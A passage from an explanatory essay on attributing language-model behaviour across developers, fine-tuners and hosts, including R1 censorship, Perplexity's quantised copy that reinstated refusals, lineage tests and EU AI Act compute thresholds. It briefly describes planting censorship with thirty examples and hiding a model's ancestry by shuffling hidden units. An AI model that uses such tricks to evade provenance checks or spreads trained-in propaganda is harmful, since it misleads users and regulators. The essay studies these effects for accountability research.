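| Gemma-2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 1.36–1.88 | 3.52–3.90 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B) | 2.57–3.05 | 3.14–3.23 |

Xu reads this as a gradient, in which base models that saw more instruction data respond better to the intervention. But the score is a poor test of that, because a low rating on any one scale pulls down a harmonic mean. The Gemma base models got only about 1.2 for following the request. Even with perfect ratings for analogy and fluency, their score couldn't have exceeded

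$$\frac{3}{1/1.2+1/5+1/5}\approx 2.4$$

The activations are better evidence. The direction associated with analogies was nearly the same in the base and instruction-tuned Qwen models, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.37 to 0.66 for Gemma. This suggests that post-training reorganised Qwen much less than Gemma. Instruction data in pretraining may not be the reason, since the families differ in many other ways. Xu lists both Llama-3.1 and Gemma as having no such data, yet Llama-3.1's base model scored clearly higher than Gemma's.

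A small $\delta$ is therefore ambiguous when the pretraining data may contain instructions. Qwen2.5's gap of 0.04 in human-likeness could mean that Alibaba's post-training had little effect, or that pretraining had already caused some of the change that post-training would otherwise have caused.

Milička and colleagues used OpenAI's davinci-002 as a cleaner base model because they can't rule out that newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, learned from other models' outputs. It is a good reference point for the style of a model that has only learned to predict text. But it is proprietary and has no publicly documented instruction-tuned counterpart from the same pretraining run, so researchers can't use it to estimate $\delta$.

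### Missing base models and open training records

Some developers release only the post-trained version of a model. Microsoft did this with Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, so nobody outside the company can estimate $\delta$ for them. Using another family's base model instead would add every difference between the two pretraining runs to the estimate. It is safest to describe what the released models do and attribute it to Microsoft's training as a whole.

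A researcher could fine-tune Phi-3-mini on several datasets and see which behaviours persist, but a persistent behaviour could come from either pretraining or Microsoft's post-training. If a developer confirms that two post-trained versions share a base model, comparing them shows how the effects of their post-training differ, but not how either version differs from the base.

Missing base models also limit which comparisons researchers can make. Binz and colleagues note that Alibaba hasn't released the larger base models for its latest Qwen generations, so their finding of a widening gap in Qwen doesn't cover the largest recent models.

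OLMo is at the other extreme, since its developers publish the data, the recipes and the models from intermediate stages. A researcher can search the pretraining text for instructions instead of relying on a developer's description of it. With the intermediate models, one can also divide $\delta$ into stages. OLMo-2 went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then preference training with DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers, so

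$$\delta = (y_{\text{SFT}}-y_{\text{base}})+(y_{\text{DPO}}-y_{\text{SFT}})+(y_{\text{RL}}-y_{\text{DPO}})$$

Gupta and colleagues found that how often OLMo-2 followed misleading cues changed most in the first stage. By then, the direction in the activations that separates following these cues from not following them was already close to its final form, with a cosine similarity of 0.83.

Each term in this sum depends on the stages before it. DPO may have changed little because supervised fine-tuning had already made the model suggestible, and it might have had a large effect if applied directly to the base model. A researcher could test this on OLMo-2, whose data and recipes are public, but would again have to make a new fine-tune.

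## Whose behaviour is it when several organisations have trained a model?

The Allen Institute carried out every stage of OLMo-2's post-training, so the model's suggestibility came from the institute whichever stage introduced it. Attribution is harder when different organisations carried out the stages. A well-documented case is how DeepSeek-R1 and its descendants answer questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek trained R1 and distilled it into models from Meta and Alibaba. Perplexity, an American search company, later fine-tuned two of DeepSeek's models to remove their censorship.

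### In the weights or on the website?

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, distinguish global censorship, where nearly all models refuse (for example, to give instructions for making explosives), from local censorship, where one developer's model refuses and others answer. To collect examples of local censorship in R1, they drew up 96 sensitive categories using an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions in these categories from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, dropped any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 remaining questions that R1 censored.

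R1 skipped its usual reasoning on all of these questions. It gave a stock answer in line with the Chinese government's position in 97.3% of cases and declined to answer in the other 2.7%.

The researchers kept only questions that R1 censored, so its 100% censorship rate on the 10,030 questions doesn't measure how often R1 censors. They also wrote 30 new questions for each category without filtering them by R1's response. R1 censored all 30 in 66 of the 96 categories. Even in the least affected category, the Great Leap Forward, it censored 20.

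DeepSeek offers R1 through a website and an API (a service that other programs can call), and people can also run the weights themselves. A refusal on the website might come from a filter that DeepSeek placed around the model. Naseh and colleagues say that R1's censorship persists when people run it locally, but their main text doesn't specify where they ran R1 for these tests. Still, R1 showed no censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate the deleted articles. This supports their claim, because a filter that looks for sensitive words would probably have blocked those requests too.

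The effect of a website is easier to see with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. It clearly refused only 13 of the same 10,030 questions when run from its weights. It was much stricter on Alibaba's official website, although the researchers give no figure.

They then tested DeepSeek's six distilled models, which it had trained on about 800,000 examples. These censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 questions. Distillation can transmit the behaviour much more strongly. When Naseh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, it censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Ten censored answers were enough to produce a rate of 82%, and the censorship spread to other sensitive topics.

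Thirty examples in 1,030 is about 3%, and the same share of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would be about 23,000. The low rates in the distilled models therefore suggest that DeepSeek's training set contained a much smaller share of censored answers, whether or not anyone at DeepSeek intended this.

### From Meta's weights to Perplexity's servers

Perplexity uses the name R1-1776 for two models. Its model card, *R1 1776*, describes the full-size one as DeepSeek-R1 with further training. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, but hasn't disclosed where the new answers came from. Naseh and colleagues asked the full-size model their 10,030 questions through Perplexity's API and found no censorship.

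The smaller model, R1-1776-70B, has a more complicated ancestry. In the metadata of its model card, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, Perplexity names DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B as the parent, which DeepSeek had trained from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The card's text describes the model as a distilled version of R1 1776. These descriptions would both be accurate if Perplexity trained DeepSeek's distilled model on outputs from the full-size R1 1776.

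Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested all three generations in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They first collected topics that a model might refuse to discuss. They then asked the model to write six requests for each topic and answer them, and counted the topic as refused if the model failed to do so at least half the time. They also tested an 8-bit copy of Perplexity's model.

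| Version | Last change to the weights | Refusals on China-related topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta's training | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek's distillation | Widespread |
| R1-1776-70B, 16-bit | Perplexity's training | None |
| R1-1776-70B, 8-bit | Rounding | Ten groups of topics |

The 16-bit version described the protests when asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, while the quantised 8-bit version refused. Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals when they used Perplexity's API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit version during development but was running the 8-bit version for customers. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

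The contrast between ten groups and none may exaggerate the change, because a topic counts as refused at three refusals in six but not at two. But a company that had advertised an uncensored model was selling access to a noticeably censored one. Its published test result could still have been right for the version it tested.

That result is hard to reconcile with the findings of Naseh and colleagues. On Perplexity's own test of over 1,000 questions, DeepSeek's 70B model scored 80.53 for censorship (apparently a percentage) and Perplexity's version scored 0.2. Naseh and colleagues measured 0.15% for the same DeepSeek model, which, if correct, means Perplexity had almost no censorship to remove.

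The tests differ in several ways that might explain this. Perplexity's questions were in several languages, and it also counted evasive or overly sanitised answers as censored. The prompt format may matter too. Both research teams found that R1's censored answers usually come without any reasoning, so a setup that makes a model reason first could hide much of its censorship. Rager and colleagues found refusals in the DeepSeek model too, so the problem was probably not only in Perplexity's test. Still, the two results, 0.15% and 80.53%, are too far apart to state a censorship rate for this model without naming the test.

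### Four comparisons

Researchers have to compare versions of a model that differ in what an organisation did to assign a behaviour to that organisation. Let $y(W,h)$ be the behaviour of a model with weights $W$ under hosting conditions $h$, which include any filters, hidden instructions and sampling settings. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the weights of two possible parent models, and let $a$ and $b$ be the changes that two kinds of fine-tuning make to $P$. The data and method that produce $a$ on $P$ produce a different change, $a'$, on $Q$.

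| Comparison | Difference to measure | What a clear difference rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child against parent | $y(P+a,h)-y(P,h)$ | The child merely inherited the behaviour |
| Siblings from one parent | $y(P+a,h)-y(P+b,h)$ | The shared parent alone explains the behaviour |
| Same tuning on different parents | $y(P+a,h)-y(Q+a',h)$ | The tuning alone explains the behaviour |
| Same weights under different hosting | $y(W,h_1)-y(W,h_2)$ | The weights alone explain the behaviour |

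Comparing each version with the one it was trained from gives the clearest results for the 70B model. Meta's Llama answered the China-related questions and DeepSeek's version refused them, so DeepSeek's training introduced the refusals. Perplexity's training then removed them, at least at 16-bit precision.

The best sibling comparison is the Taiwan experiment, because the researchers knew exactly how the siblings' training data differed. R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, are also siblings, both descended from DeepSeek-V3-Base. V3 censored 13.4% of the 10,030 questions, which suggests that something in R1's post-training made censorship more common. But the gap is partly an artefact, because the researchers had chosen questions that R1 censored. They also ran V3 on Microsoft's cloud service, where the hosting may have differed. Even a fair comparison would only distinguish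 between two parts of DeepSeek's own work.

DeepSeek's distillation comes close to the same tuning on different parents. The censorship rates were 0.26% to 0.30% for the four Qwen models and 0.15% and 0.25% for the two Llama models. These are too low to say much about the parents. The parents might also have differed before the tuning, in which case the quantity of interest is

$$\big[y(P+a,h)-y(P,h)\big]-\big[y(Q+a',h)-y(Q,h)\big]$$

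If this is near zero, the tuning had about the same effect on both parent models. Repeating the Taiwan experiment on a Llama model could show whether this kind of censorship is easier to train into Meta's weights than into Alibaba's.

QwQ-32B is an example of different hosting, assuming that Alibaba's website ran the same weights that people could download. With R1-1776-70B, customers who used Perplexity's API also got different answers from people who ran the 16-bit version, but the API served an 8-bit copy with different weights, so this compares a model with one derived from it. An outsider who saw only the refusals couldn't have told whether a filter or a change to the weights caused them.

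Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends holding external filters fixed when measuring what fine-tuning does, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that store a model's knowledge, while a company can add or remove a filter without changing the weights. The first three differences in the table therefore use the same $h$ on both sides.

### Where did the 8-bit refusals come from?

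The 8-bit copy of Perplexity's model almost certainly inherited its refusal from DeepSeek's training, even though the 16-bit model didn't refuse. The copy began its answer about Tiananmen Square with "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", then said it was an AI assistant designed to be helpful. Naseh and colleagues recorded the same stock refusal from R1, and rounding errors alone could hardly have produced it. An 8-bit copy of Meta's original Llama would be a useful check, since it should have no such refusals to recover.

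Rager and colleagues didn't establish how rounding brought the refusals back. One possibility is that Perplexity's training changed many weights by very small amounts. Suppose the available 8-bit values are 0.001 apart and the training moved a weight by 0.0002. About four times in five, the weight would round to the same value as in DeepSeek's model. Otherwise it would round to a value 0.001 away, so the average change would survive, but with a lot of noise added. That noise might be enough to weaken the effect of Perplexity's training.

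If this account is broadly right, it makes no sense to attribute a percentage of the refusals to DeepSeek's training and the rest to the rounding. All ten groups of refusals disappear without the rounding, and they would presumably disappear without DeepSeek's training too, so each cause accounts for all ten.

### The credit assignment problem

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe a related difficulty with products such as ChatGPT, where the language model is only one part of the system that answers a user's question. The provider may also have added hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, and usually doesn't disclose how the system chooses each token from the model's probabilities. Any of these can change the answer, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the behaviour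 to attribute to the language model. The researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

A test of 17 models by a member of Taiwan's parliament shows the difficulty. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked each model ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and in English through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts. An answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass, so a failure isn't necessarily a refusal. DeepSeek-R1 failed every question in both languages, while Llama-3.3-70B passed nine of ten in each. For several questions, Qwen3 Max returned a server error instead of an answer. Ko takes these errors as a sign that the questions were filtered before they reached the model, but acknowledges that his test can't fully separate the effects of the weights from those of the hosting.

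He also cites *R1dacted* for the claim that R1's censorship transfers to the models distilled from it, although the rates measured there were at most 0.30%. His suggestion that DeepSeek deliberately trained its models to spread propaganda abroad is, as he says, speculative.

Michaelov and colleagues point out that a researcher who has a language model's published weights can run it without the rest of the product, which is enough to measure what the model does and compare it with other models. To study the other parts of the system, researchers would need the provider to publish those too. To find out why a model behaves as it does, they may also need its training data, intermediate versions, or several training runs. DeepSeek hasn't documented the pretraining or post-training data for R1, according to the European Open Source AI Index's entry *DeepSeek R1*.

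When several organisations have trained a model in turn, researchers who have the weights from every stage can tell which organisation's training introduced a behaviour. The weights don't show which training examples caused it or whether anyone intended it. Rager and colleagues say their method can't distinguish deliberate training from accidental generalisation.

The version of a model that a hosting company runs can differ from the published one. Perplexity's API, for example, was running a quantised copy of the company's own model. Michaelov and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they recommend hosts of open models to researchers without powerful computers and say that such services solve the problem of knowing which version is being tested. A researcher who uses a host should at least ask about the numerical precision and, where possible, compare a sample of the answers with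 those the published files produce.

Some claims about behaviour don't depend on which organisation's training caused it. A customer who gets a refusal from Perplexity's service can correctly report that the service refuses, without knowing why.

### Causing, failing to prevent, and being answerable

An organisation causes a behaviour if the behaviour would not have occurred without something the organisation did. It fails to prevent the behaviour if it could have stopped it and didn't. It is answerable for the behaviour if others can fairly demand an explanation or a remedy from it. Whether they can also depends on what the organisation knew, controlled and promised.

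DeepSeek's training was a cause of the refusals in the 8-bit copy, but Perplexity is more answerable to the customers who encountered them. Perplexity had promised an uncensored model, chose to run the quantised copy, and could have found the refusals by repeating its own test on that copy. Meta's weights were also a cause, but only in that the model wouldn't exist without them. It wouldn't make sense to ask Meta to explain the refusals, so causing something isn't enough to make an organisation answerable for it.

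It's harder to say how far the first developer should be held responsible for behaviour that further training easily produces. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot that refuses to help with crimes, and a small company trains it on harmless customer-service conversations, after which it helps with crimes. The company caused the change, but it had no reason to expect it and may lack the skill to test for it.

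The best argument for holding the developer partly responsible is that fragility is a property of the weights it released. One can define it as

$$F(W)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[y(W+\Delta_D)\big]-y(W)$$

where $y$ is the rate of some bad behaviour, $\Delta_D$ is the change from fine-tuning on a dataset $D$, and the average is over the ordinary datasets that people are likely to use. If the same harmless training spoils one developer's model and leaves another's intact, the fine-tuners can't be the reason for the difference. Gemma-2B, for instance, got much more toxic after training on a harmless dataset, while Llama-2 barely changed. Developers know that people will fine-tune their models, and often release the weights for that purpose. A developer can estimate $F$ before release by making a few fine-tunes itself, at a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining. It is also the only party that can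 fix the problem for everyone, whereas thousands of fine-tuners would each have to discover it separately.

However, the developer doesn't choose what others do with its weights, and usually can't see it or undo it. Almost any capable open model can learn almost any behaviour. With just thirty examples, Naseh and colleagues trained Alibaba's model to repeat stock answers about Taiwan, and it would be unreasonable to blame Alibaba for that. Developers also may not know how to make safety training survive later fine-tuning. If they were held responsible for every model built from theirs, the cautious ones might stop releasing weights, and those who modify models would have an excuse for not testing their own work.

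These objections are convincing when someone sets out to change a model's behaviour, but much weaker when the fine-tuning is ordinary and harmless, because the fine-tuner then made no harmful choice that could shift responsibility away from the developer. It seems reasonable to hold a developer partly answerable if such training affects its model much more than comparable ones and the developer either didn't check for this or didn't warn anyone. If every comparable model is equally fragile, the developer may owe its users a warning but is hardly at fault for not solving a problem that nobody has solved. In both cases, $F$ depends on fine-tuned models, so a study that tests only the developer's releases can't measure it.

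## How can a researcher tell what a model was fine-tuned from?

Researchers need to know a fine-tune's parent to compare the two models. They also need to know it to exclude third-party fine-tunes from a study, because a fine-tune with no declared parent looks just like an original model. Model cards are often missing or incomplete, so researchers have developed ways to infer ancestry from a model's outputs and weights.

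### A coding model with an unnamed parent

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, released a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 and advertised it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built it from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn found out within hours by routing the editor's network traffic through a local program and reading the name of the model it requested. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* gives that name as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". (The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's own employees with the discovery.)

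Cursor confirmed it. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Moonshot said Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial arrangement, so the problem was that Cursor had not disclosed it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does name Kimi K2.5 as the parent, and describes further pretraining on text that was mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same Kimi weights.

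Cursor's Composer 2 is a third-party fine-tune because it started from the weights of another company's model, Kimi K2.5, even though Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on Composer 2 had gone into the base. On the day of its release, a researcher who wanted only original models would have had no reason to exclude it, and anyone who also tested Kimi K2.5 would have counted the same pretraining run twice.

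### What the model card can establish

The model card is the obvious place to start because a researcher can read it without access to the model. But many models have no card, and *TokenPrint* (2026) notes that existing cards may omit the parent model.

A model card can also be false. Someone might copy a model and claim to have trained it, which users could flag on the Open LLM Leaderboard, or claim that a popular model descends from their own to get credit for it. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider both kinds of fraud in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* and say that sites hosting open models often have no effective way to verify ancestry.

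The name Fynn found was also only a label, and a company can call a model anything it likes. The name was a good reason to ask Cursor about Kimi, but the company's confirmation is much stronger evidence.

### Recognising a parent from its descendants' answers

If a model's weights are private, an outsider can still send it prompts and compare its answers with those of possible base models. *Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) describes an early contest, held in August and September 2022, to see how well this works. Participants received access to twelve anonymous fine-tunes and had to match each to one of eleven listed base models, or say that it came from none of them.

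Thirteen teams submitted answers, and the best matched seven of the twelve fine-tuned models to the correct base model. Random guessing would have matched about one. The top three teams all worked by hand. They asked the models about the current president or COVID-19 to estimate when a base model's training data ended, and tried prompts in Chinese and Indic languages to see which languages it had learned. Some also noticed that two models took much longer to load, and matched these to the largest base models. The winners used 1,212 queries, while the organisers' automatic method used 500,000 and matched six models correctly.

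No team identified the parent of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on COVID research. The model's knowledge of the pandemic may have made its base seem newer, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Fine-tuning can add misleading clues as well as remove useful ones. Merkhofer and colleagues warn that manual reasoning won't scale to many candidates and can't positively identify a parent when the other candidates can't be ruled out.

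Automatic methods soon improved. *Matching Pairs* (Foley, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate classifier to recognise the answers of each of ten base models, then attributed each fine-tune to the base model whose classifier accepted the most of that fine-tune's answers. The best version correctly attributed eight of ten fine-tunes, compared with five for rules based on the contest winner's approach.

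### PhyloLM's family trees

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method from population genetics. Geneticists compare populations by how often each variant of a gene, or allele, occurs in them. In PhyloLM, each prompt corresponds to a gene and each possible next token to an allele. The prompts are unfinished lines of mathematics or code, and they must not be too easy or too open. Every model completes "May the force be with" in the same way, for example, so that prompt can't distinguish between models.

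If $P_1(a\mid g)$ is the share of model 1's answers to prompt $g$ that are $a$, the similarity of two models is

$$S=\frac{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_g\sum_a P_2(a\mid g)^2}}$$

and their distance is $D=-\log S$. Suppose that on a single prompt one model answers "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20%, while another splits 60% to 40%. Then $S$ is about 0.94 and $D$ about 0.06. Two models that never give the same answer have $S=0$ and are infinitely far apart. The researchers used 128 prompts and sampled 32 answers to each, which takes 4,096 short queries per model. Because models divide text into tokens differently, they compared the first four characters of each answer instead of the first token. A standard algorithm then turned the table of distances into a tree.

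A family tree built from mathematics prompts exactly matched the documented history of five fine-tunes descended from Mistral 7B. With code prompts, the branches were right but the algorithm put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, most families formed clear groups.

The exceptions show that a group in such a tree isn't proof of descent. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were placed close together although different organisations had pretrained them, probably because all three were trained on versions of the Common Crawl web archive. The algorithm also places every model at the tip of a branch, so Mistral 7B appears beside its descendants rather than as their ancestor. Finally, the algorithm requires every model to complete exactly the same text. Chat services add hidden tokens to a prompt, so Yax and colleagues could include only 14 of the closed models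 in the tree with the open ones.

### How often do output tests accuse the wrong model?

Newer output tests make far fewer mistakes when the list of candidates is short. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied one called Model Provenance Testing to 160 descendants of 16 base models. This test checks whether a model's outputs agree with a candidate parent's more than unrelated models' outputs do. It identified 146 of the 160 true relationships and gave one false positive in 2,400 comparisons between a descendant and the base of another family.

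That is an impressive result, but a researcher who doesn't know where a model came from may have to check many more candidates. *Stemma* (2026) reports how many true relationships its own test detects when it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, because a wrong accusation can do serious legal and reputational harm. At that rate, comparing one model with 1,000 unrelated candidates would produce about ten false matches. At a rate of one in 2,400, it would produce 0.4 on average, although a single false alarm is too little evidence to estimate that rate well. It makes sense to use an output test to narrow down the candidates and then check the weights if they are available.

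### Testing whether two models had separate starts

*Independence Tests for Language Models* presents a test with a precise null hypothesis, which is that two models descend from separate random starting weights:

$$H_0:\ \theta_1 \perp \theta_2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two models, and $\perp$ means statistical independence. Two models trained on identical data still satisfy $H_0$ if each started from its own random weights. If one is a fine-tune of the other, or both are fine-tunes of a third model, $H_0$ is false.

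The test works because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. Each layer contains thousands of these units, which compute intermediate numbers. Swapping two of them, along with their connections, doesn't change the output. Random starting weights don't favour any order, and the usual training algorithms treat all positions alike. So if two models are independent, unit 57 in one should resemble unit 57 in the other no more than it resembles any other unit. Fine-tuning normally leaves each unit in its place, so the units of a fine-tuned model should match those of the original position by position.

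To check this, the researcher takes the same layer from both models and describes each hidden unit by its incoming weights, or by its activity on a set of test inputs. The next step is to compute the cosine similarity between every unit in one model and every unit in the other, and find the one-to-one matching $\pi$ with the highest total similarity. For $h$ units, the Spearman correlation measures how close this matching is to the original order:

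$$r = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

If every unit matches its counterpart, $r=1$. If only the last two of five units are swapped, $r=0.9$. For independent models, $\pi$ is a random shuffle, so $r$ should be near zero. A standard formula converts $r$ into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if $H_0$ is true. The researcher then combines the p-values from all the layers into one.

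The paper applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. Among the pairs it lists that include Llama 2, the related ones had p-values below about $10^{-307}$, too small for the computer to represent, while the unrelated ones had p-values from 0.16 to 0.88. The test also detected Llemma's relation to Llama 2, although Llemma, a mathematics model, had 750 billion tokens of further training. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. By one common measure, CodeLlama's outputs differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did, even though CodeLlama is descended from Llama 2.

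As a further check, the researchers trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random initial weights. The weight tests showed no sign that the models were related, so training on the same data wasn't enough to cause a false positive.

They also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral AI. The p-value for Miqu and Meta's Llama 2 70B was again too small to represent, while the p-value for Miqu and Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same architecture, was 0.571. The test shows only that two models are related, but other evidence, such as Meta having released Llama 2 first, makes clear that Miqu was built from Llama 2's weights and not the reverse.

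### Hiding a model's ancestry

Someone can easily defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The model's outputs stay the same, but its units no longer match the parent's by position. The paper therefore offers a second version for models such as Llama, whose layers combine two sets of incoming weights for each unit. This version matches the two models' units twice, once with each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling changes both matchings in the same way, so they still agree.

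This version also works for models of different sizes, and it showed which layers Meta had reused from Llama-3.1-8B in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Its p-values are no longer mathematically guaranteed, but for the 141 unrelated pairs they were distributed roughly as true p-values would be.

### Which model came first?

Release dates can show which of two related models is the parent, but they may be missing or misleading for two anonymous uploads. Li and colleagues propose using a third model from the same family to tell them apart. Suppose two fine-tunes changed the parent's weights by $u_1$ and $u_2$. The directions from the parent to the fine-tunes are $u_1$ and $u_2$, which usually have little in common. The directions from the first fine-tune are $-u_1$ to the parent and $u_2-u_1$ to the second fine-tune. These are more alike because both undo $u_1$. If the two changes are equally large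 and unrelated, the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0 from the parent and about 0.71 from the fine-tune.

The test therefore picks the model with the lower similarity as the parent, and it was right for 95.3% of parent-child pairs among 176 language models. It can fail if one child has changed much less than the other. If one child's change is a tenth as large as the other's, a cosine similarity of just over 0.05 between the two changes is enough to make the test pick the wrong model.

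Li and colleagues treated the parents declared on Hugging Face as the correct answers, so some of the test's apparent errors may be errors in the model cards. A bigger concern is that the test's accuracy on these models may not carry over to models whose makers are hiding the parent, since people who declare a parent have no reason to disguise it.

### Combining weights and answers

Shang and colleagues use both kinds of evidence to test whether one model is the parent of another. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's and add the difference to an earlier set of weights from the same family. The result is a third model that should contain the knowledge that fine-tuning removed or altered. They ask all three models the same 300 questions and use a small trained network to check whether the answers of the child and the third model together account for the parent's. The table compares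 this method with an older one that uses only weights.

| Family | True links recognised, new method | False alarms, new method | True links recognised, older method | False alarms, older method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 80% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99% | 1% | 79% | 21% |

The new method is clearly better, but the researchers collected only 27 Llama models and 51 Qwen models, so the differences between 1%, 2% and 3% mean little. They also tested whether the method could reject a false claim that one model is another's direct parent. In the Llama 3 family, a true parent would score higher than a false one about 98% of the time. The method requires the weights of both models, which an outsider often can't get. Shang and colleagues imagine a court ordering a company to hand them over.

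A merged model has more than one parent, so a test that identifies only the most likely parent will miss the others. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes returning a set of models designed to contain every true relative with a chosen level of confidence.

Distillation is harder still to detect, because the student can copy a model's behaviour without inheriting any of its weights. In image classifiers, Shang and colleagues' method recognised 99% of ordinary fine-tunes, but only 76% of the best distilled copies and 36% of the worst. Tests also differ on whether a distilled model counts as related to its teacher. *Stemma* treats it as a relative, while *Independence Tests for Language Models* treats the two as independent if their weights were initialised separately.

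## Who is legally responsible for a modified model?

Regulators have to decide who must document a fine-tuned model, test it and report accidents, even when the original model is known. The European Union decides this mainly by how much computing power the modification used. California and New York also set thresholds for computing power, but they regulate only the developers of the largest models.

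### The EU's one-third criterion

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The Act recognises that people may fine-tune such a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when the fine-tuner becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens.

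The Commission measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. A text-generating model trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP normally counts as general-purpose. Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the Act presumes the model is among the most advanced and carries "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties.

A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion for this, the Commission uses

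$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

where $C$ is training compute in FLOP. The draft had a fixed threshold of about $3\times10^{21}$ FLOP for every model, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

For a model with eight billion weights that took $10^{24}$ FLOP to train, a modifier would meet the criterion by using more than $3.3\times10^{23}$ FLOP. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so training compute is $C\approx 6ND$ for $N$ weights and $D$ tokens. By this approximation, the developer trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and the modifier would need about 7 trillion. Because full fine-tuning leaves $N$ unchanged, the criterion amounts to training on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did.

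The Dolly dataset, which made Gemma-2B eight times as toxic, has 15,000 examples. Assuming a generous 500 tokens per example, one pass through it would take about $3.6\times10^{17}$ FLOP on this model, which is too little by a factor of nearly a million.

If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other model. In the example, the threshold would fall to $3.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, a tenth of its previous value. A company that spent $10^{23}$ FLOP on the modification would be well under the threshold if the developer had published its training compute, but over it if the company had no way to estimate that figure.

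In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion, but Cursor's Composer 2 may be one that does. Cursor's vice president said that only a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the original model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold. This relies on the company's own figure, and some of Cursor's computing may not count. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the weights, and reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing to generate answers. Still, Cursor would exceed the threshold even if only an eighth of its computing counted.

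Several companies could modify a model in turn without any of them meeting the criterion. If three companies each add a quarter of the original training compute, none reaches the one-third threshold, although together they have added three quarters.

### What an EU provider has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider doesn't take on the original developer's paperwork. For a model without systemic risk, the modifier must document the modification for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, both covering only the data it added. If it releases the model free of charge under an open licence, it generally doesn't have to provide the documentation, but it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary.

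A modifier has much heavier duties if the original model carries systemic risk. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model carries it too, so the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission's *General FAQ* leaves out these duties when it describes a modifier's duties as documenting the changes and the new data.

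Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya reads the guidelines as requiring a modifier who meets the criterion to comply immediately. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, gained its power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

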